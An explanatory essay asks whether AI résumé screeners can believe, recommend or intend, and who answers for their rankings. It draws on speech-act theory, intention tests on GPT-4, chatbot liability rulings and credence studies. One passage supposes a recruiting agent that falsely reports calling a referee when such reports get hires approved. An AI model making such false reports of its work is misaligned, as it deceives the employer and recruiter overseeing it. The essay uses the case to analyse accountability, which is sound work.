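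A speaker can perform a speech act without holding the belief it expresses. *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter by Searle, allows that an act can still be performed when a condition that is part of its notion is unmet. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle adds that insincere speakers still express the belief they lack. That is why "I state that A is stronger, but I don't believe it" sounds wrong, while "The consultant stated that A was stronger, but didn't believe it" sounds ordinary.

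*Is Searlean insincere promise a speech act* argues, however, that a promise made with no intention of keeping it is not a promise. The argument is hard to extend to recommendations. An employer who finds out about the larger fee will complain that the consultant recommended A for money, and that complaint makes sense only if the consultant did recommend A.

But the consultant does have beliefs about A and B, and misrepresents them. So the example shows only that a recommender need not hold the matching belief, not that something with no beliefs could recommend anyone. Similarly, although people can apologise without meaning it, a parrot that has learned to say "sorry" has not made even an insincere apology.

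The state of mind a recommendation expresses also depends on what kind of act it is. In Searle's scheme, assertions express beliefs and requests express desires. Some philosophers treat advising as a kind of assertion, and others treat it as closer to a command (the directive view). Habgood-Coote (2024) rejects both views in *Thinking Together* and holds that to advise people is to think through their problem with them and leave the decision to them. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, sides with the directive view and holds that the speaker's intentions determine which act the speaker performs. Joseph Raz, whom Kim discusses, thought that an adviser need only intend the hearer to believe what the adviser says, not to act on it.

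Marina Sbisà's rules for advice, which Kim revises, don't include sincerity. The adviser must have authority and competence, the hearer must have a real choice, and the words must point to a course of action and be recognisable as advice. If the recruiter can't depart from the ranking, the screener isn't giving advice under these rules.

### Accepting that A ranks first

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from *acceptance*. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. We can't believe things at will, but we can decide to accept them. A defence lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that a client is innocent while believing that the client is guilty.

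Recruiters do this too. Suppose the employer's criteria give 40% of the marks to years of experience, which the recruiter considers a poor guide to ability. The recruiter applies the criteria anyway, ranks A first and recommends A, while still believing that B would do the job better. If the employer knows that the recruiter is only applying the employer's criteria, the recruiter has deceived nobody. This is better evidence than the crooked consultant that recommending doesn't require belief, because nothing is wrong with the recruiter's recommendation.

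In some ways acceptance suits the screener better than belief does. It doesn't require feelings, so the question of machine consciousness matters less. It can also be limited to one task, as when a recruiter accepts different premises for two clients. If a screener treats experience as decisive for one vacancy and irrelevant for the next, and we call those premises beliefs, its beliefs seem strangely unstable. The vendor could look for acceptance by telling the screener to ignore degrees and checking whether it does so throughout its scores, reasons and suggested interview questions.

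Acceptance is hard to apply to the screener because, for Cohen, it is voluntary. The recruiter could object to the 40% rule. A spreadsheet also works from whatever premises its user types in, and it seems odd to say that it has adopted a policy. A language model that refuses an instruction to mark down older applicants comes closer to acceptance, since it uses some premises and rejects others, although its developer may have trained it to refuse. So acceptance fits the screener better than belief only if we loosen Cohen's requirement of choice. Even then, "On your criteria, A ranks first" would be a more accurate report than one beginning "I believe".

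### What a ranking reveals about preference

Economists often infer preferences from choices. If someone picks A when B is also available, the choice reveals a preference for A, provided that it is consistent with the person's other choices. Consistency requires *transitivity*, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The order of the options also shouldn't matter. If a screener always picks whichever résumé comes second, its choices don't reveal a preference for any candidate.

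Transitivity is a weak test of preference. A screener that scores each résumé separately and then sorts the scores always passes, even if the scores are random, because if 82 is more than 76 and 76 is more than 71, then 82 is more than 71.

Direct comparisons may not be transitive, since A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. With three candidates, there are three comparisons and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of results. Only two of the eight are cycles, so tossing a coin for each comparison would give transitive results 75% of the time. With five candidates, there are ten comparisons and 1,024 possible sets of results. Only 120 of these are free of cycles, one for each way of ranking five people, so coin tosses would give transitive results about 12% of the time. A vendor that wants evidence of a preference should test more than three candidates and present each pair in both orders.

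Even if the screener passes, the preference might be the employer's. The employer's prompt specified skills, and fetching a blue shirt for a customer doesn't show that a shop assistant likes blue. The vendor could test this by changing the instructions. If B moves to the top when the employer asks for early availability instead of skills, the ranking is following the employer's preference.

Suppose two résumés match on everything the employer listed, and the screener repeatedly picks the one with more polished prose, though the employer never asked for that. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, this one belongs to the system, even if nobody at the vendor intended it. But a recommender doesn't need a preference of its own. The recruiter who dislikes the 40% rule, for example, recommends A despite preferring B.

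### Would the screener still recommend A if A already had an interview?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention roughly as follows. An agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

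The formal version compares expected utilities. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative policy, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y only if, for some π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is fixed as it would be under π

The definition excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy this condition. Using a set allows for people who act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons alone would have been enough. She intends all three outcomes, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect of giving. The definition applies the same restriction to circumstances, so that agents don't intend outcomes they believe they can't affect.

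Let Y be A getting an interview, and suppose the recruiter always follows the recommendation. If the screener's utility is 1 when A gets an interview and 0 otherwise, recommending A gives it 1. Recommending B would normally give it 0, but gives it 1 if A's interview is guaranteed. Since 1 ≤ 1, the screener intends A to get an interview. Now suppose its utility is 1 for naming the candidate who fits the criteria better, whatever happens afterwards. Recommending A still gives it 1, but recommending B gives it 0 even if A's interview is guaranteed. Since 1 > 0, the screener doesn't intend A to get an interview. It is more like an examiner who marks scripts accurately and doesn't care who gets into university. The second utility probably better describes a tool that returns one score and one sentence.

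Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which checks whether the system acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. In one demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help. In another demonstration, they gave the model the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said "banana" but kept hinting when the user said "apple", so it had not intended to make the user say "apple".

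The vendor could add "A already has an interview" to the prompt and run the comparison again, with "B already has an interview" as a control. If the screener was asked which candidate is stronger, it should still name A, and the test would then give no evidence that it intended A to get an interview. A recruiting agent that can book interviews should instead stop trying to arrange one for A once it learns that A has a booking. Under this definition, it would have intended A's interview and the necessary steps towards it, such as getting A's phone number. It need not have intended B's rejection, which could be a side effect like the loss of Alice's car. This doesn't settle whether the law would treat B's rejection as intentional.

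An answer can also change for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. Similarly, the screener might treat "A already has an interview" as evidence that A is good, or as a hint that the recruiter now wants to hear about someone else.

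Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural test may attribute intentions to any system that adapts to such changes. A short script that skips applicants who already have interviews would pass. They think the attribution is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent, and they say it is unclear how well language models fit that description.

An adviser may not need to intend that A be interviewed. On Raz's view, the relevant intention is that the recruiter come to believe what the adviser says. The vendor would test for that intention by telling the screener that the recruiter is already convinced about A and seeing whether it stops making the case for her.

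### Can the sentence mean anything without intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the sentence about A has a literal meaning, and their argument relies on a more basic kind of intention. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none of these. If both premises are true, the screener has not told the recruiter anything about A, even though the recruiter thinks it has.

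Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If the speaker means the animal and everyone else can see a cricket bat, most of us would say the speaker said something false, so the speaker's intention must have fixed the meaning. Pronouns and words like "tall" raise the same problem, and the vendor's sentence contains both kinds. "Her skills" must refer to a particular woman, and "stronger" needs a standard, such as fitness for this vacancy or general engineering ability. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. They think it is enough that a speaker's thought explains the speaker's words, even if the speaker didn't consciously plan what the words would mean.

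They support the second premise by describing how language models work. Software first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever sense of the word the writer meant. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design marks its data as language. The model learns to predict tokens, and they argue that this is what it intends, if it intends anything.

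This is the weaker of the two premises. The claim about "bat" is true of a model's first step, but later layers combine each vector with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" gets different vectors in sentences about caves and cricket. Inferring that a model intends only to predict because it was trained to predict also risks the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn about. Facts about tokens and training are not enough to show that models lack communicative intentions, though these objections don't prove that models have them.

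Other critics attack the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. They suggest that a language model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Saul Kripke, reply that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor.

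Cappelen and Dever try to explain how a system could refer to someone without intending to. They propose that a name can refer to whatever was the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a system giving a man called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. A hiring system would face the same problem whenever an applicant shared a name with somebody well known.

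Another reply is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. For instance, we can infer each of two statements from a sentence that joins them with "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and".

The most important reply for hiring software is Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with a photocopier. A photocopy of a book has meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, but only because a copier preserves the author's meaning, which they think language models don't do. Some screeners might preserve a person's meaning. If someone at the vendor wrote "I believe [name] is the stronger candidate" and the software only fills in the name, the sentence could get its meaning from that person, as a form letter does. When they discuss "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an exception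 for an output that takes its standard from the user's prompt. A prompt that defines "stronger" as "meets more of the listed requirements" would supply such a standard. On their view, then, two screeners could display the same sentence and it could be meaningful in only one case.

The recruiter could still learn from either sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give a model's output *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, much as they might read words in a trail left by an ant. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* starts from the same puzzle. Widely accepted theories imply that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, yet people may sometimes have more reason to trust them than to trust other people. If ersatz meaning is enough for the recruiter to act on, a meaningless output can still favour A while the recruiter decides what to do next.

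### Who is speaking to the recruiter?

A sentence can have meaning without being asserted, as when an actor speaks a line. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Neither requirement mentions belief. A language model with only its initial training doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still can't be sanctioned.

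After a bad hire, the employer could stop using the screener and the vendor could retrain it. Neither would punish the screener, any more than returning faulty scales to the shop punishes the scales. A consultant who gave the same bad advice would lose fees and reputation. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there is a serious case that chatbots already make assertions, though they also give weight to the objections.

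Alternatively, the screener could be asserting something on someone else's behalf, which philosophers call *proxy assertion*. A press officer who announces that "the company believes the product is safe" speaks for the company and may privately disagree. If the screener is like the press officer, we should ask what the company believes, not what the screener believes. Butlin and Viebahn discuss AI systems that generate proxy assertions for people. Williams and Bayne doubt that proxy assertion resolves the dispute about chatbots.

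It isn't obvious which company is speaking through the screener. If it is the employer, it is telling its own recruiter that A is stronger, which amounts to talking to itself. The vendor is a more natural speaker, but nobody there has heard of A. Press officers usually pass on what their company has already decided, whereas the screener may produce a judgment that no person has made. The vendor could commit in advance to whatever the screener outputs, but its contract might say that the scores are for information only. If the employer then writes to B, "We believe other candidates were stronger," the employer is clearly speaking, even if software drafted the email.

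On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claim, in a judgment that was not yet final in early June (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, consistent with a Canadian decision of 2024 (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The two directors presumably knew their own qualifications, so the clinic may have had to answer for a statement that neither of them believed.

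English law is less settled. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, notes that traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. AI systems are not legal persons, so claimants have to seek redress from the companies that develop, operate or deploy them (New Law Journal, *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount*, 2026). The German case also concerned what a firm's chatbot told consumers, but B never sees the sentence about A, so B's complaint would have to be about the rejection.

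## Whether accountability depends on calling the system a believer

Suppose B complains, and the employer replies, "Our system decided that other candidates were stronger." Critics of mental verbs think this reply is false, because software doesn't decide anything. They also think it lets the employer avoid responsibility, because B now has nobody to argue with. This second objection could be sound even if software can decide things.

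### The computer as scapegoat

In 1996, the technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. So many people work on a system that it is hard to find the one at fault. Developers treat bugs as natural hazards. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. People also blame the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applies this list to machine learning.

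People are tempted to blame the computer because it has often taken over the work of someone in a position of responsibility. A recruiter used to read all the applications and answer for the shortlist. Now that the screening system reads them, the blame seems to pass to it along with the work. Nissenbaum also observed that people who have found one explanation for a harm tend to underestimate the part that others played. Anyone satisfied with the true explanation that the system ranked B lower may never ask who wrote the criteria.

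Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the death but didn't intend it. Cooper and colleagues allow that a machine-learning system may make a choice in some sense, but not with the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. It is risky to base human accountability on the system's lack of intention, since a recruiting agent might count as intending A's interview under Ward and colleagues' definition. But the case for holding people accountable doesn't need that premise, because a client who hires a killer is guilty even though the killer has intentions too.

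Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about legislation. The phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system's output and somebody's decision to use it, and presents people's choices about data, objectives, thresholds and deployment as the system's own judgment. Brookings wants statutes to describe systems as detecting, classifying, scoring or ranking, and to keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. It also wants lawmakers to name the parties. Instead of "AI verifies identity", they could write that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm with a defined threshold, and that a particular developer trained the algorithm on specified data.

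On this usage, the screener ranked the candidates and the recruiter decided. If the employer had set the threshold at 80 and automated the rejections, it would have decided about B when it chose that rule. A column in Communications of the ACM (2018) describes automated share trading in the same way, as a program carrying out someone's earlier decision to sell when a share loses a certain percentage of its value. The column extends the point to models that learn from examples, because their designers chose which inputs to match with which outputs. This is less convincing, because a screener could learn to favor polished prose without anyone at the vendor choosing that preference or even knowing about it. The vendor may then be at fault for not testing the screener, but it would not have decided to favor polished prose.

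Removing the mental verb doesn't make a sentence name the people responsible. "A recommendation was generated" doesn't mention a believer, a vendor or a recruiter. According to the column, people used to blame absurd tax bills on "computer error", which isn't a mental term. The column's best substitute for "the algorithm decides that X" is "the result of the programmed assumptions is that X", which doesn't specify whose assumptions they were. "The screener ranked A first" follows Brookings' rule about verbs but also leaves out the people involved. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, suggest asking who is using the model and what they are using it to do. A writer has to name someone to answer that, so it is a better safeguard than a list of approved verbs. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers shift blame when the verb changes.

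### What accountability takes besides belief

A three-year-old who believes there are biscuits on the top shelf may pull the shelf down to get them, and a dog that believes its ball is behind the sofa may break a lamp getting to it. We explain what they did by what they believed, but we expect the parent or owner to answer for the damage.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) distinguishes being an intentional agent from being fit to bear responsibility. An intentional agent needs only beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, so many animals qualify. To be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over which option it takes. Showing that the screener has beliefs would therefore leave most of the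 conditions for responsibility unproven.

The knowledge and control needed to hold a party accountable depend on the charge. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two standards. Deliberate wrongdoing requires that the party had a free choice and actually knew the facts. Negligence requires only that the party caused the damage and failed to avoid a consequence it could reasonably have foreseen. An employer that never knew its screening system marked down applicants for career breaks would not have committed deliberate wrongdoing, but it might have been negligent.

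Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires being able to answer questions and face consequences. The table shows which of the four conditions each party in the running case meets.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Ability to answer | Ability to bear a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Has the résumés and criteria, but perhaps nothing about how the employer uses the scores | Produces the scores, but can't change the threshold or stop a rejection | Can write reasons, which may not be what drove the score | Has no money, job or reputation to lose |
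| Recruiter | Can read both applications, given time | Can still invite B, if the employer permits it | Can explain the rejection, but not the 76 | Can lose pay or the job |
| Employer | Knows the vacancy, the threshold and the recruiter's workload | Chooses the tool and how much weight it gets | Can justify the process to B | Can pay damages and lose applicants |
| Vendor | Knows the prompt and the test results, but has never heard of B | Can change or withdraw the product, but not reverse the rejection | Can explain the design | Can lose customers and perhaps pay damages |

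The screener does worst in the last column. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes AI systems as having no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and denies that better engineering will make them capable of moral responsibility. List sees no barrier in principle to AI systems being morally responsible. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley points out that the public can pressure a large company more easily than a crowd of anonymous individuals, and that the company can reprogram its product. This is a fair reply to the view that software always weakens accountability, but in Masley's example the company is held accountable rather than the computer.

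The screener's ability to write reasons is the most misleading entry in the table. A forum discussion, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, observes that until recently anything able to give reasons for its conduct could also be held to account, so nobody had to ask which of the two abilities mattered. The screener can produce a long defense of choosing A, but B still can't get an apology, a second interview or money from it.

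Another problem the table shows is that the vendor has most of the knowledge of the model, while the employer has most of the control over its use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires one party to have both at the same time. The employer could ask for the vendor's test results before buying, and if it didn't, its ignorance isn't much of an excuse.

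### The responsibility gap

B could be treated unfairly even if everyone involved took care. In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make such cases common. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for what it does when it works as the manual says, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. Matthias imagined a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can be held responsible.

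*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents. Users, developers and deployers lack complete control over what an agent does, and the agent lacks the legal personhood, intent or capacity to answer for its actions in their place.

But responsibility shouldn't require complete control. Employers don't completely control their human recruiters either, and nobody concludes that a biased recruiter leaves a responsibility gap. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer or operator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. The vendor could foresee that its screener would misjudge some applicants, even if it could not have foreseen B's 76.

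Matthias's argument is also weaker for hiring than for lifts, for two reasons. His machines rewrite their own rules while they operate, whereas a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer replaces them, so the vendor can test the model before selling it. Matthias also considers having a human expert check each diagnosis made by lung cancer software, and rejects this only because the software was meant for places without an expert. An employer with a recruiter on staff does have an expert, and if the recruiter had no time to check the recommendations, that is because somebody chose that workload.

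Some responsibility gap may remain. List, adapting a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, says one occurs when something that is only a minimal agent does X, nobody else is fully responsible for X, and a person who had done X would have been responsible. The last condition rules out many rejections. A careful consultant who preferred A on the evidence would have done B no wrong, so there is no blame to assign when a screener does the same. The first condition requires the screener to be an agent of some kind. If it is just a tool, a bad ranking is an ordinary product fault or accident and falls outside the definition. Calling the screener a believer doesn't harm B any more than calling it a tool, but it can make the same harm look like an action for which nobody is responsible.

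### Corporations as the model

In response, List considers holding the agent itself responsible, as we already do with companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet nobody bore what seemed an adequate degree of legal responsibility, because the failure was the organisation's and the law focused on individuals. If the law had treated the company as an agent with its own responsibility, the penalty could have fallen on the company's assets or its permission to operate.

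Here, attributing beliefs and goals to something nonhuman helps to hold it liable, the opposite of what the scapegoat argument predicts. Saying "The company knew the doors were unsafe" would accuse the company without excusing its directors, since List still holds people responsible for what they did as managers, owners or designers. Whether such language weakens accountability therefore depends on whether the thing described can answer for harm and pay compensation, not on the mental verbs alone.

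List points to compliance departments and ethics committees, which let a company consider whether a plan is wrong and drop it. Outsiders can also argue with the company and get reasons in reply. In 2021 List thought that AI systems fell well short of this. Language models now discuss right and wrong fluently, so in that respect they seem closer to companies than AI systems did then. But the screener, unlike a company, can't reopen B's application after losing an argument about the rejection.

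The comparison with companies is weaker when it comes to money. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, asks who would hold the funds to compensate people. If the AI system is not a legal person, its corporate developer most likely would, which makes this ordinary corporate responsibility under another name. A company also consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it. A screener has no such members. The vendor's engineers made it, the employer bought it, and neither controls it as a board controls a company. The law professor Daniel Gervais adds that human minds decide what legal persons do. List accepts that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist, and thinks this makes it easier to see the system as a separate agent. That may be so, but it also means that a fine on the screener would reach no one, whereas a fine on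 a company reaches people who can change its conduct.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner, to account. Holding the AI itself to account has some appeal when nobody can find its owner, but that reason doesn't apply to B, whose employer can be found.

As a fallback, List suggests that regulators could allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take it on in full. Where neither is realistic, List suggests strict liability, which makes the owner or operator pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. The reply objects that this assigns too much responsibility instead of too little, because it deliberately holds people liable who were not fully to blame. For medical AI it prefers no-fault insurance, which compensates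 the injured without pretending that someone did wrong. Insurance might pay B for lost earnings, but B may most want an explanation of the rejection, which insurance wouldn't oblige anyone to give.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, and worry that companies could benefit from this. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company could escape those rules if it could hand a task to a program and then point out that the program intended nothing.

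Ayres and Balkin would apply to AI programs two methods that the law already uses on people. The law can ascribe an intention, by presuming that those who act intend the foreseeable consequences, or it can ignore intentions and measure conduct against an outside standard, usually what a reasonable person would do. People and companies would have to meet the standard. Replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not, in general, reduce anyone's duty of care. An employer that replaces its recruitment consultant with a screener would owe B as much care as before.

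People could be held responsible in three ways. They may answer for what the program does on their behalf, as employers do for staff. They may answer for their own carelessness in designing, training or supervising it. And those who host a program for others to use may answer for foreseeable harm. The first most obviously applies to B's employer, and the other two to the vendor.

According to Ayres and Balkin, the best reason for considering a person's state of mind in law is to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for innocent remarks that turned out badly, they would say less. Programs have no liberty to protect and don't fall silent out of fear, so there is no loss in judging them by their outward behavior.

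Suppose a background-checking tool invents a theft conviction for B. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, as with a defective product. They would not ask whether the tool was malicious or compare it to a careless journalist, because language models don't investigate before they write. That contrast with journalists is less accurate now that an agent can search court records before it reports on B. Under their approach, B would still sue the people who built and used the agent, whether or not it searched.

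Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think this approach gives up the word "intention" too readily. They argue that intent in law has never simply described what is in a mind. In the American case of Lucy v. Zehmer, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court held him to it because it judged his intent by how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, without making the system a legal person.

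The two proposals differ on whether AI systems have intentions in any useful sense, but both hold the same people responsible. The standard of care matters more. If "reasonable" testing requires very little, a vendor can meet that standard with a screener that treats B badly, and winning the argument over whether the screener "believes" its recommendation won't help B.

### What the mental verbs are good for

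In *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Ali Hasan warns against taking words like "know" and "think" literally but admits they are hard to avoid. These words help people write prompts, anticipate what a system will do and describe its errors. A recruiter who reads "The screener thinks the gap in A's résumé is unemployment" can see at once what went wrong and what to add, which would not be clear from a list of activations.

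"Deceived" is harder still to replace. Suppose a recruiting agent writes that it has called A's referee when it hasn't, and does this mostly when the recruiter has complained about delays. "The agent output a false sentence" is too weak, because a broken call log could have the same result. To describe the behavior mechanically, we would have to say that the agent's records showed no call, that it reported one anyway, and that it tends to do so when a false report will get the hire approved. Brookings objects to headlines in which AI systems "lie" or "scheme", because such words could imply agency where there is none. But the words also mark a distinction that affects what the vendor ought to answer for. A broken log needs a patch, whereas a habit of making false reports that get hires approved raises questions about how the developer trained the model and whether the vendor tested it.

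In the forum discussion, the original poster accepts that "the model wants to avoid the filter" can predict behaviour well, but worries that the phrase also implies that someone is doing the wanting, which no prediction has tested. A commenter replies that the phrase is a useful metaphor, like the "legs" of a table, which nobody takes to mean that the table can walk.

Recruiters may not always be so clear about the metaphor. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, suggests that people half understand what they say about AI. They may agree that a driverless car made a mistake, that mistakes require intentions, and that driverless cars have none, without noticing the conflict. Deroy examines official language such as "trustworthy AI" and finds few strong arguments for using human terms in it. This seems right for statutes and letters to applicants, whose readers, unlike two engineers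 discussing a fault, can't ask what the writer meant.

### "The system believed A was better"

The column in Communications of the ACM shows what a full paraphrase looks like. "The system decides that one offender is more likely than another to reoffend" becomes a statement that factors which a software company's staff selected, quantified and ranked in advance produce a higher number for the first offender. The column concedes that such paraphrases are unwieldy. Here is one for "The system believed A was better":

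The vendor's engineers chose a language model that another company had trained, and wrote a prompt telling it to score résumés against the employer's criteria. The employer set a threshold of 70. The model scored A's résumé 82 and B's 76, and the vendor's software put A first and displayed a sentence recommending her. The employer gave its recruiter one afternoon for 400 applications. The recruiter read A's application, glanced at B's, invited A and rejected B.

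Each of these sentences names a party and an act that B can ask about, and most of what they say is easy to check. They also show something the original sentence left out, which is that B passed the threshold, so the rejection came from a hurried recruiter rather than a rule.

The paraphrase takes about 80 words instead of six, and it loses information. "Believed", if it was accurate, also implied that the screener would keep favouring A unless it received new evidence. The paraphrase covers only what happened once, so the vendor would have to add the results of repeated tests to recover the rest. Neither version shows where the six-point difference came from.

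The employer's letter to B can leave out both the slogan and the full history. The employer could write, "Our recruiter rejected your application after our screening software scored it below another candidate's." It could also write, "Our recruiter rejected your application because our screener believed another candidate was stronger, and we are responsible for using it." A philosopher might dispute the word "believed" in the second version, but B would still know whom to contact about the decision.

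## Tests of belief in language models

If an employer tells B that its screener "believed" another candidate was stronger, the employer is making a factual claim about the screener. Output from the screener that includes the words "I believe" is not enough to support that claim. Researchers have looked for better evidence in how consistent a model's answers to different questions are, in the activations behind those answers, and in how the model responds when someone presses it to change an answer.

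### One hidden number behind 16 answers

A recruiter who thinks it 70% likely that candidate A will be the better engineer will probably say "about 70%" when asked, accept an even bet on A, and refuse a bet worth taking only if the chance is at least 90%. A single degree of belief, or credence, explains all three responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single credence could also explain the responses of nine language models.

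The tests used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown fact. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a game where players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the cases describing social science experiments, the unknown was whether the first of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

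For every case, the researchers put 16 separate prompts to the model. In three of them they asked how likely the fact was. In the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to judge how sure it needed to be, and the other 12 supplied a rule in one of three forms, for example:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
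- accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

Anyone who wants only the best average result should answer all three the same way, because "yes" becomes the better choice in each once the probability reaches one third.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. When they ask for a probability, the answer should fall near z. When they ask for a decision, the formula is:

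log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If z is 0.7, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If α is 0 and β is 3, the odds of "yes" are 2.33³, or about 12.7, so the model outputs "yes" about 93% of the time. If β is 0.5 instead, the odds are about 1.5, and the model outputs "yes" about 60% of the time. As β rises, the model's decisions go from depending only loosely on z to nearly following a fixed cutoff, and changing α moves that cutoff. Each of the 13 decisions has its own α and β, but z has to stay the same throughout.

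The formula has to be this rigid because, with complicated enough decoding rules, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and the test would be meaningless. Smolin and Wilder therefore required β to be positive, so a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. Wilder points out more generally in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system, like the spreadsheet that sorts applicants by score, can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. For a system to have a belief, its behaviour must be predictable in the particular way that a belief would make it predictable.

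After fitting the formula on some of the cases, the researchers tested it on new ones. They inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs that the prediction put in the right order, counting only pairs of cases where the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions rose only weakly and noisily with z.

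Two further checks strengthen the result for the strong models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions, so z doesn't seem to be a proxy for a more complicated mixture. When the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and used it to predict decisions in the third, accuracy stayed high for the best models but fell considerably for the weaker ones.

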